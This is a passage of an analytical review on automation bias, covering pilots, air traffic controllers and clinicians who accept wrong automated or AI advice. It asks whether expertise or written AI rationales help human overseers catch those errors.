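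The pilots' own answers show that most of them knew what evidence a shutdown required but didn't insist on it when the message appeared. Their shutdowns therefore can't be defended as caution, even though a 747 can fly on three engines and a real fire could destroy the aircraft. An overseer's description of how she checks AI outputs is likewise poor evidence of how she actually checks them, even if the procedure she describes is correct.

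Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots justified the shutdown by citing several indicators that they "remembered" as confirming the fire but that had not been present. Mosier calls this "phantom memory". In the 1998 experiment, 67% of the pilots recalled at least one such indicator.

She attributes this to a difference between two kinds of judgment. When looking out of the window, experienced pilots often judge their distance from the runway by recognizing when the view "looks right", while novices calculate it. Checking whether the instruments are consistent with one another and with what the aircraft should be doing takes step-by-step analysis, but modern displays are designed to look simple, which encourages quick recognition instead. A pilot who knows the full pattern of an engine fire may then see one part of it and mentally fill in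 the rest.

Mosier concludes that experience can work against a pilot in an electronic cockpit. Her argument is plausible, but she cites no comparison with novices. Someone who had never learned the signs of an engine fire would be unlikely to falsely remember them, but might shut down the engine just as quickly. So the false memory could be typical of experts even if they don't make the wrong decision more often than novices.

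### Why false memories matter when checking a reason

When a radiologist checks an AI system's stated reason, she is looking for a confirming sign. Suppose the system reports pneumonia and cites a shadow in the lower right lung. She looks at the film, accepts the diagnosis and writes "shadow confirmed". If her memory works like the pilots', she could write this about a clear film. An auditor would count her note as independent support for the system's reason, even though the note came from the system's explanation and her knowledge of what pneumonia usually looks like.

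A written rationale might produce this error more easily than the fire message did. The message didn't mention the five other indicators, so the pilots had to supply the missing ones themselves. A rationale names the sign and often its location, and a reader could later mistake that description for something she saw. The experiments with pilots did not test this.

They also do not show when the false memories formed. The pilots may have misread the panel during the flight, or they may have acted on the message alone and filled in the other signs when asked to explain their decision. In the first case, the radiologist would have looked and still got it wrong, so telling her to look would not help. In the second, she would never have made the check she later reported. Having her record what she sees before she accepts the output would help in the second case, and perhaps in the first.

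### Wrong advice about ice

In an experiment on in-flight icing published in 2001, Sarter and Schroeder tested advice that was closer to an explanation. Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft stall, but the two recoveries are nearly opposite. After a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. After a tail stall, the pilot usually pulls back and retracts the flaps. The wrong recovery can make the stall worse.

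Twenty-seven pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions with no aid, with a "status" display that showed where ice was forming, or with a "command" display that gave the settings to use. Compared with no aid, either display improved the pilots' performance when its information was accurate and worsened it when the information was wrong. The harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

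The result for unfamiliar conditions is some of the better evidence that domain knowledge protects people from faulty automation. The same pilots faced both familiar and less familiar conditions, so the comparison avoids the many other differences between pilots and students. But unfamiliar icing may also have been harder to handle for other reasons, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

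The comparison between the displays is harder to apply to AI rationales. A status display, like a rationale, gives a pilot something to reason from, and a wrong status display was safer than a wrong command display. But the pilots saw status information instead of a command, rather than as a reason for one, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding an explanation. A false status display also still did harm, because a pilot who believes the ice is on the tail and reasons correctly from that will choose the wrong recovery for an iced wing.

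### Where controllers looked

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied experienced air traffic controllers, who had to spot pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close together. An automated aid warned them of these conflicts in advance, and when it worked they did better than without it. When it failed to flag a conflict, they were more likely to miss it (an omission error) than when they worked without the aid.

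Eye tracking showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than when they worked manually. This suggests that they missed the conflict because they were checking the display less, even though they still had the skill to recognize it.

Parasuraman and Manzey built on results like this in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. "Complacency" here means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures. They argued that it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that automation bias depends partly on the same process. Both occur in experts as well as beginners, and Parasuraman and Manzey thought that simple practice doesn't remove complacency.

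Some of the best support came from experiments in the 1990s by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers kept a moving target centered with a joystick and managed fuel, while an automated system watched the engine gauges and sometimes failed. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability rose and fell. They caught nearly all of the failures when watching the gauges was their only task, so the one-third rate came from combining several tasks with a system that seemed predictable.

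Time pressure has a similar effect on pilots. In a later experiment that Mosier describes, pilots who saw contradictory information generally took longer, looked at more instruments and double-checked more often. When they had to reach a diagnosis quickly, they searched less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate. A radiologist with a long queue of films may therefore accept more wrong outputs than a less skilled colleague with time to spare. For the same reason, simulator error rates, which often come from busy people, may be too high for an overseer who has a single output to judge and no other work.

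Neville Moray, a human-factors researcher, objected to the word "complacency". If an aid fails once in a thousand flights, it makes sense to check it only occasionally, and a person who does so will sometimes miss a failure. Many experiments stage a rare failure after a long run of good performance, when someone who sensibly checks only occasionally is most likely to miss it. To establish complacency, researchers would have to show that people check less often than the aid's reliability justifies. This is a fair defense of the pilots and controllers, but it is less useful to an organization that has hired an overseer specifically to catch rare failures.

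The attention account also doesn't explain every error. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss cases of "looking but not seeing". In a simulated spacecraft life-support system, for example, some people followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had called up the readings that contradicted it. Such errors may be more important for AI rationales, because readers usually learn from a rationale where to look. A radiologist is unlikely to skip the part of the film mentioned in the rationale, but she may still misjudge it or neglect the rest.

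### Pilots compared with people who cannot fly

Pilots and controllers clearly make these errors, but that doesn't show whether they make more or fewer than other people would. The closest counterpart to the pilot experiments is in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights, following a target with a joystick, watching gauges and pressing buttons as they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them about events. Skitka told them that the aid could fail but the other instruments were always accurate.

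The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong prompt for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Skitka counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button, which somewhat understates both miss rates. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, or 65%, although accurate instruments contradicted them, and all but one student followed at least one.

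These students underestimated the aid's accuracy. Its directives were correct 94% of the time, but the students' average estimate was 82%. They still followed it when it was wrong. General scepticism about an AI system may therefore give little protection unless it leads the overseer to check particular outputs. The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

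At first sight, the pilots did worse than the students:

| | Students (Skitka) | Airline pilots (1998 experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed problems that the automation did not flag | 41% | 55% |
| Followed a wrong prompt or alert | 65% | 100% |
| What the wrong output concerned | Gauges and map points | An engine fire |
| Missed the same problems without the aid | 3% | not measured |

The students and pilots did different tasks, so the numbers don't show that pilots are more easily misled. Pilots had more reason to act on an alert, because ignoring a real fire could mean losing the aircraft, while a student who ignored a correct prompt lost a point in an experiment. The silent failures in the pilots' flight system may also have been harder to notice than a gauge entering a red zone. Without a figure for how many of those failures the pilots would have missed unaided, nobody can tell how much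 the automation worsened their detection.

In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) ran parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. The comparison shows that people make both kinds of error even without professional experience. In both groups, people who felt more accountable for their performance made fewer errors.

Singh and colleagues (1998) compared pilots and non-pilots more directly, testing how well they monitored automation during flight-like tasks. The pilots caught more of the automation's failures, but both groups became complacent. This supports the prediction that skilled people accept fewer wrong outputs, at least for omission errors. The study doesn't show whether the pilots did better because they know about engines or because they have long practice at dividing their attention among instruments. A radiologist or programmer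 might have similar domain knowledge without that practice.

Victor Riley's experiments from the mid-1990s seem to suggest the opposite. He had students and airline pilots play a computer game in which they sorted characters while doing a tracking task. They could do the sorting themselves or hand it to an automated system that sometimes failed. The pilots relied on the automation more than the students did, and many kept using it while it was failing.

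However, sorting characters requires no knowledge of flying, so the pilots were not experts at this task. They probably brought to it a habit of relying on automation, learned over years of work with systems that almost always functioned properly. Singh's result and Riley's are therefore compatible. Skill at the task helps people notice failures, while long experience with reliable automation may make them more likely to depend on it. A senior radiologist who has used the same AI system for years has a lot of both. A study that records only her years of service could find that experience helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on which effect is larger.

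## Clinicians given wrong AI advice, by experience

Pilots and students mostly did different tasks, so it is hard to say which group resisted faulty automation better. Medical studies allow a closer comparison because researchers have given the same wrong AI output to clinicians at different career stages. The output was usually a category, a mark on an image or a percentage, with little or no reasoning, so these experiments can't measure the explanation effect either.

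### Mammograms with a wrong category attached

The usual benchmark is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The suggestion was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

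| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference | Difference as a share of the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points | 75% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points | 69% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points | 45% |

Very experienced readers did best, but they still misgraded more than half of the 12 mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion. They graded five or six correctly on average, compared with two or three for inexperienced readers.

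The differences overstate the harm from the wrong suggestions. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the first column of percentages shows accuracy with right suggestions, not unaided accuracy. All three groups score about 80% there. Beginners working alone would be unlikely to match colleagues with years of practice, so the right suggestions probably raised their scores. If the beginners would have graded 50% correctly without help and the very experienced readers 70%, then wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 30 points for the beginners and 25 for the very experienced, a much smaller gap than the one between 59.9 and 36.8.

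A reader who gave a wrong grade after a wrong suggestion either followed the suggestion or made some other mistake, so the inexperienced readers accepted at most 80.2% of the wrong suggestions and the very experienced at most 54.5%. When the suggestion was right, accepting it meant giving the correct grade, so the acceptance rate equals accuracy. The very experienced readers accepted right suggestions at least as often as the other readers did, which suggests that they could spot errors rather than that they distrusted the system in general.

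Dratsch and colleagues also scored how strongly readers leaned toward a suggestion that was higher than the true category. Inexperienced readers scored 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2. Leaning this way leads to needless follow-up, and a reader who is good at recognizing harmless findings can resist the suggestion by looking at the film.

When the suggestion was wrong, the moderately experienced readers were only 5 points more accurate than the inexperienced ones, so the evidence that experience protects accuracy comes mainly from the five most experienced readers. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the group sizes and those five readers' average experience, which was more than 15 years. It also shows a heat map that readers could turn off, so the advice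 included more than the suggestion itself.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) accepts that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible, but doesn't accept that it measures the size of the effect in practice. The system was simulated, no patient depended on the readings, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a clinical system makes. It isn't clear whether the high error rate increases or reduces the measured effect. Readers who keep seeing errors have reason to become suspicious, so the experiment could understate how often a radiologist would follow wrong advice when it is rare.

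### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing baseline and used commercial software. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Ten of the scans had at least one false mark, where the software had mistaken a loop in a vessel or another harmless feature for an aneurysm. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery on a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present".

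| Readers (3 per group) | Falsely marked spots rated "certainly not present", without AI | With AI | MRI follow-ups recommended for these spots, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

The very experienced readers seem to have been better at judging a mark once somebody had pointed it out. Greater initial certainty about these spots doesn't explain why they held steady, because the groups started level. With three readers per group, though, one unusually suggestible resident or stubborn neuroradiologist could account for much of the difference.

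The beginners also gained the most from the same software. The scans contained 12 real aneurysms, so each group of three readers had 36 chances to find one. The beginners found 25 of the 36 alone and all 36 with the software, while the very experienced group went from 34 to 35. Taking the software away from the beginners, whom it misled most, would have prevented 12 unnecessary MRI recommendations but lost 11 detections.

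When a disease is rare, most alarms are false, so putting false marks on half the scans is not an unrealistically harsh test. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine marks from a system of typical accuracy will be right. Someone overseeing such a system mainly needs to be good at dismissing false alarms, and the very experienced readers did this well.

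The radiologists might dismiss fewer marked findings in a hospital. Two of them said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even when they doubted there was an aneurysm. An expert can see that an output is wrong and still act on it, so the acceptance rate in practice may be higher than a test of judgment predicts.

### Students, trainees and qualified staff

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones, using X-rays of arms and hands. The AI system was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Participants first judged three examinations unaided, then saw a heat map, and finally saw the system's verdict ("pathology" or "no pathology") with its confidence as a percentage.

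When the system's verdict was wrong, the students' accuracy fell 9.6 points, from 59.0% to 49.4%, and the qualified radiographers' fell 4.3 points, from 68.6% to 64.3%. Both falls are measured from unaided accuracy, so they measure harm more directly than Dratsch and colleagues' figures do. But they rest on very few decisions. The radiographers made 39 final decisions on examinations that the system got wrong, so a fall of 4.3 points amounts to fewer than two decisions. Rainey and colleagues averaged accuracy across examinations, and pooling all the decisions gives falls of about 6 points for the students and 4 for the radiographers. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Over 40% of the participants did the test on a mobile phone.

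When the AI's verdict was right, the radiographers' accuracy rose by 14.7 points and the students' by 13.0, although the radiographers reported changing their minds after the verdict only 19.3% of the time, against 32.7% for the students. The radiographers were apparently better at judging when to change their minds.

The newest comparison, from October 2026, shows the largest effect of training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 15 written breast-imaging cases to 20 radiology residents. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast radiology rotation. Each case came with an estimated risk of cancer and a short statement of what that risk meant. Each resident saw correct estimates for some cases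 and wrong estimates for others.

The early residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later, in 58 of 75 decisions when the estimate was right and 34 of 75 when it was wrong. The advanced residents did so in 68 of 75 and 67 of 75. On the cases of cancer, the early residents made the right decision 23 times out of 25 when the estimate was right and 12 out of 25 when it was wrong. The advanced residents also rated their confidence in the estimates more accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median rating was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the early residents.

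These results do not show that two more years of residency make a doctor nearly immune to wrong advice. ChatGPT wrote the cases, and two radiologists edited them until the findings fitted the diagnosis, so trained readers worked from a clear description and had no image to interpret. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, which makes them more like the blunders that Sheridan and Reingold's chess experts never chose than the good but inferior moves that half of them did. An estimate that was 15 points off, on a film with a faint shadow, would be a harder test. The study also had no unaided condition, so part of the early residents' drop may again come from losing helpful advice rather than from being harmed by wrong advice.

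When the estimate was wrong but residents had put the case in the right diagnostic category, they still followed the estimate's wrong advice about what to do 19.4% of the time. Anyone checking overseers' work would miss these errors by reviewing only how the residents read the findings.

### Cancers the software left unmarked

In most of these experiments, clinicians could see the wrong output and dispute it. An AI system can also err by failing to flag a problem, and skilled readers have done badly in such cases.

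Before modern AI, hospitals used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious areas of a mammogram for the reader to inspect, as a second check. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined cases in which the software failed to mark a cancer. Professionals who read the mammograms with the software found fewer of these cancers than professionals who read them without it.

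*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013), a later analysis by some of the same researchers, is especially useful because it sorted readers by measured skill, while most studies use job titles or years of experience. The six readers who were best at telling cancers from normal cases had a detection rate 14.5 percentage points lower on the 15 difficult cancers when they used CAD, a loss of about two cancers each. The other 44 readers' detection rate rose by 1.6 points on 45 easier cancers, most of which the software had marked. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the software had seemed to make no difference on average.

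This analysis was exploratory and covered six people, and some readers at the top of a group of 50 rank there partly by luck. But the pattern makes sense. A missing mark makes no difference to a weak reader, who would miss a difficult cancer with or without the software, but a strong reader who could have found the cancer alone can be led to do worse, as many of Bilalić and colleagues' chess players were.

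The problem persists with AI systems newer than CAD. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a current commercial AI system. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% (about ten) unaided and 39% (five or six) with the AI. The readers did better with the AI on the 14 normal cases it wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21%.

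AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when unaided, but only two did with AI help. The readers did better even though the AI had wrongly marked three regions, with low suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. They may have taken the low scores as reassurance, in which case this kind of false alarm was partly good advice.

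The order of the rounds could also explain both results, because every reader did the unaided round first. If readers had simply become more reluctant to call patients back by the second round, they would have found fewer cancers and cleared more normal cases, as they did. The eye tracking gives some reason to attribute the results to the AI, because the readers' gaze changed only where its output was wrong. But on the missed cancers, their fixation rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second, a small change beside the 32-point loss. A study that randomized the order would do more to separate these explanations than a finer analysis of these ten readers could.

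The loss also applies only to cancers the AI misses, and Taib and colleagues deliberately included many of these (14 of 40). If a system misses one cancer in ten, a 32-point loss on those cases lowers overall detection by about 3 points, and better detection of the other nine may more than offset this. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading.

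When the AI wrongly marks a vessel, a specialist can look at it, recognize a harmless loop and reject the output. When the AI fails to mark a cancer, nothing prompts her to look there, and her skill at recognizing cancers is of little use if she has glanced past it. Her confidence in the system may make this worse. Many of Kim and colleagues' readers assumed that commercial software must have been tuned to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced readers who are used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

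A written rationale can also omit findings, and the experiments with unmarked cancers suggest that a radiologist's expertise will protect her less well against those omissions than against errors about the finding the rationale names.

### Resisting wrong advice or resisting all advice

Small experiments tend to produce striking results, partly by chance and partly because journals prefer such results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) is a useful check because it left out every study with fewer than 30 participants. That rule alone removed 222 studies at the last stage of screening, and it would exclude four of the experiments above, those with 27, 20, ten and nine readers. The 45 remaining studies had a median of 86 participants.

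Jackson and colleagues thought that reviews of older decision-support software, including a 2012 systematic review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, could not settle the question for AI, which is more complex and less transparent. The older work had already produced mixed findings on experience. Rainey and colleagues describe a later experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt in which prescribing software improved accuracy at every level of experience, but experienced users changed their minds less often.

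In the larger AI studies the pattern is much fainter:

| What the studies compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often experts and non-experts agreed with the AI | Experts less often in 4 studies, no clear relation in 7 |
| How often they followed wrong advice | Experts less often in 2 studies |
| How much AI help improved their performance | About equally in 9 studies, non-experts more in 6, experts more in 2 |
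| How much they trusted the AI or found it helpful | Experts less in 4 studies, no relation in 1 |

The count of seven null results is somewhat uncertain because the review gives references for only three of them. Most of the studies also defined experts by years of experience or level of training, which could obscure a real effect of skill. Only two studies directly support the claim that experts follow wrong advice less often, and those two and a handful of small experiments are not enough to establish it as a general rule. None of the studies in the table clearly shows that experts follow wrong advice more often when they can see it.

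In one study from the same review, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment than when they saw it afterwards, which goes against a common recommendation. The study had only 56 participants, and the order that gives the best average accuracy may not be the one that best protects people from wrong outputs.

Knowing about AI does not appear to substitute for knowing medicine. Two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed found that AI knowledge either had no effect on performance or harmed it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI literacy, worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions. Physicians who received suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received suggestions without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped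 somewhat, but trained physicians could still be misled.

Jackson and colleagues think expertise mainly makes clinicians less willing to accept AI advice of any kind. On this view, experts avoid more of the AI's mistakes but also miss more of its help, which suits them because they have the least to gain from it. This is a reasonable reading of the trust ratings, but it fits less well with the experiments that report correct and incorrect advice separately. Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced readers accepted correct suggestions as often as the beginners did, Rainey and colleagues' radiographers gained as much from correct verdicts as the students did, and the advanced residents trusted correct estimates more than the early ones did.

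The four studies in which experts agreed with the AI less often do not show which of the two accounts is correct. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment used 40 test mammograms, 28 with right AI suggestions and 12 with wrong ones. Across all 40, the very experienced readers agreed with the system at most 74% of the time and the inexperienced readers at most 80%. From those totals alone, the experienced readers would seem more sceptical, but the whole difference came from the wrong suggestions. Only 13 of the 45 studies in the review separated the cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong.

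## Clinicians given wrong advice with an explanation

A clinician who is shown only a wrong category or a false mark on a scan has no reasoning to check. If the system also gives a reason, checking it may expose the error, but the reason may also persuade her. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, use the term "white-box paradox" for the danger that an explanation people find clear and reassuring can lead them to follow wrong advice more often than they would have without it.

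### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared advice with and without explanations, for both lay people and physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the work under a different title on August 4, 2026.

In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus, an ordinary mole. The AI system was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Its help took one of four forms. About half the participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's help, so the experiment could measure how much the help changed their answers.

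| Form of help | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction with a confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

All three kinds of explanation moved people further toward the AI's answer than the prediction alone did, and written reasons moved them furthest. The explanation effect of the written reasons was 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points. Because there were only two possible answers and each person saw two wrong predictions, this is about one extra error for every eight people.

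The evidence for that figure is weaker than it appears in the table. After adjusting for age, gender and similar differences, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra harm at 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from 13.7 points of extra harm to 1.3 points of benefit. The evidence is stronger when right and wrong predictions are analysed together, because the gap between the gain from right predictions and the loss from wrong ones was significantly larger with written reasons. Lay people clearly followed the AI more when it gave reasons, probably including when it was wrong.

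Written reasons still produced the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so they would improve average accuracy for any system that is right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation weights a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. The AI's help raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but only 0.5 points on melanomas.

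Xu and colleagues gave each photograph and its diagnosis to a separate model, GPT-4V, and asked it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about what the diagnosing network had responded to, so its explanations could match the network's actual reasons only by coincidence. The experiment therefore comes close to testing unfaithful explanations, although it had no faithful ones for comparison.

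GPT-4V rarely invented a sign. More often, it cited a real criterion that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. For example, when the network mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves.

A tutorial had just taught the participants the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that begins with asymmetry, border and color, and the prompt told GPT-4V to use the same rule. They could recognize each reason as a proper one, but had little ability to judge whether a mole was asymmetrical enough to matter. Lay people also tended to trust the written explanations whether three dermatologists rated them good or poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they even found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A little domain knowledge may therefore make an explanation more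 persuasive without enabling people to check it.

### Physicians naming rashes

The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, which was to type up to three possible diagnoses for a skin condition shown in a photograph. Without AI help, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points, compared with 21.6 when it came with heat maps, 21.0 with similar photographs and 17.7 with written reasons. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any form of help.

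Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians, unlike lay people, resist wrong advice. They acknowledge that the two experiments aren't directly comparable, and the difference in tasks matters a lot. Lay people started at 69.7% accuracy, so they had many right answers that wrong advice could change. If the physicians' unaided accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong was near their average, they had only about 11 or 12 such answers in every 100.

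Accuracy also doesn't measure most of the ways a wrong diagnosis could have misled them. Suppose the patient has psoriasis, and a physician first writes "eczema" but changes her answer to Lyme disease after reading the AI's reasons for it. The AI has misled her, but her accuracy is unchanged because both answers were wrong. Nearly nine in ten of the physicians' first answers were wrong, so they could have switched from one wrong diagnosis to another many times without affecting the result. The result does suggest that the few who had the right diagnosis mostly kept it.

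Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her own training. Expertise might plausibly protect someone this way, but the explanation fits these physicians poorly. Their three guesses together included the right diagnosis only 16.1% of the time, so they usually had no correct diagnosis to check the AI against.

It is also uncertain whether physicians did best with the prediction alone. They did 8.1 points better with it than with written reasons, but the 95% interval ran from 4.4 points worse to 20.7 points better. The researchers split the physicians among eight conditions, so if the groups were about equal, roughly 19 people saw written reasons after judging alone. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. Another possibility is that some physicians found GPT-4V's reasons weak and rejected a correct diagnosis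 because of them, as experts marked down good explanations that contained irrelevant neuroscience.

Written reasons did appear to help physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI help. This matters for oversight because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague. Among lay people, written reasons for wrong predictions weakened the match between confidence and accuracy.

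### Medical students on the same task

Expertise is better tested by comparing people on the same task, so it is useful that Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI confirms that the published version of the study includes the students and reports the same difference.

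The researchers classed participants as "deferential" if all their correct answers came on cases where the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among participants with more knowledge of skin disease.

The measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each rash would have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of missing both of two cases that the AI also got wrong, and could be counted as deferential. Physicians who were better at diagnosing rashes would appear less deferential even if they were equally suggestible. The student comparison agrees with Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, but it is weaker evidence about resistance to explanations than the large number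 of participants might suggest.

### Radiologists with step-by-step rationales

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on a task close to their ordinary work. They had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each read 20 short case descriptions with CT or MRI images and typed a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4, either as a short output with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or as a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis.

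| Form of advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help | How often they followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short output | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Each range gives one figure for wrong diagnoses with correct explanations and another for those with incorrect explanations. Radiologists followed the wrong diagnoses less often when the explanations were correct. The rationale group has only one figure because none of its wrong diagnoses came with a correct explanation.

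This is the best result for rationales in the medical literature covered here, and it conflicts with the white-box paradox. Radiologists who read rationales followed more than 90% of correct diagnoses and only 30.4% of wrong ones. The share of wrong diagnoses followed was about the same with the short output. Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly larger than chance would produce.

Part of that gain came from better advice, because the prompt that produced the rationales also led GPT-4 to one more correct diagnosis than the short output and three more than the top of the ranked list. Rationales kept their advantage when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but they made no significant difference in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with rationales, 89.6% with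 the short output and 95.8% with ranked lists. Radiologists working alone already got 77.6% of them right, which left little room for one format to outperform the others.

The figures for wrong diagnoses also come from different sets of cases, because GPT-4 made four errors with rationales, five with the short output and seven at the top of its ranked lists. The 30.4% is based on 23 radiologists and four cases. Some of the radiologists may have made the same mistake without GPT-4, particularly if the case was misleading. The short output also contained more than a bare answer. It averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for a rationale, and sometimes paraphrased the case. Explanations probably had a small effect in this experiment, but it could have been a few points in either direction.

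Specialization made little difference to the ranking of the formats. Spitzer and colleagues looked separately at radiologists reading cases in their own subspecialty, such as neuroradiologists reading brain scans. Compared with no help, rationales raised these readers' accuracy by 13.0 points, the short output by 7.9 and ranked lists by 3.7. Only the gain from rationales was significant. General radiologists reading all 20 cases also did better with rationales than with ranked lists. The pattern was similar for radiologists with more than 12 years in the field and those with less. These comparisons measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether subspecialists rejected more of the wrong diagnoses.

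### Right diagnoses with faulty reasons

When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if its rationale was correct and 94.0% of the time if its rationale was incorrect. Spitzer and colleagues think rationales help because physicians can check the reasoning and catch errors. If so, the radiologists should have been warier of diagnoses with incorrect rationales.

The radiologists may have noticed the faults. Suppose GPT-4 correctly diagnoses a brain abscess but misdescribes the scan. A radiologist who notices the mistake but can see the abscess should still accept the diagnosis. The figures therefore can't separate radiologists who noticed the faults in a rationale from those who believed it.

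The results do show that the radiologists were not noticeably less likely to accept the system's diagnosis when its reasons were faulty. Their selectivity must therefore have come mainly from judging the diagnosis against the images and the case description. The rationale may have helped by directing them to the relevant findings, even when it described those findings badly. But that benefit gives little reason to expect the same radiologists to notice when a rationale misreports what led the system to its answer.

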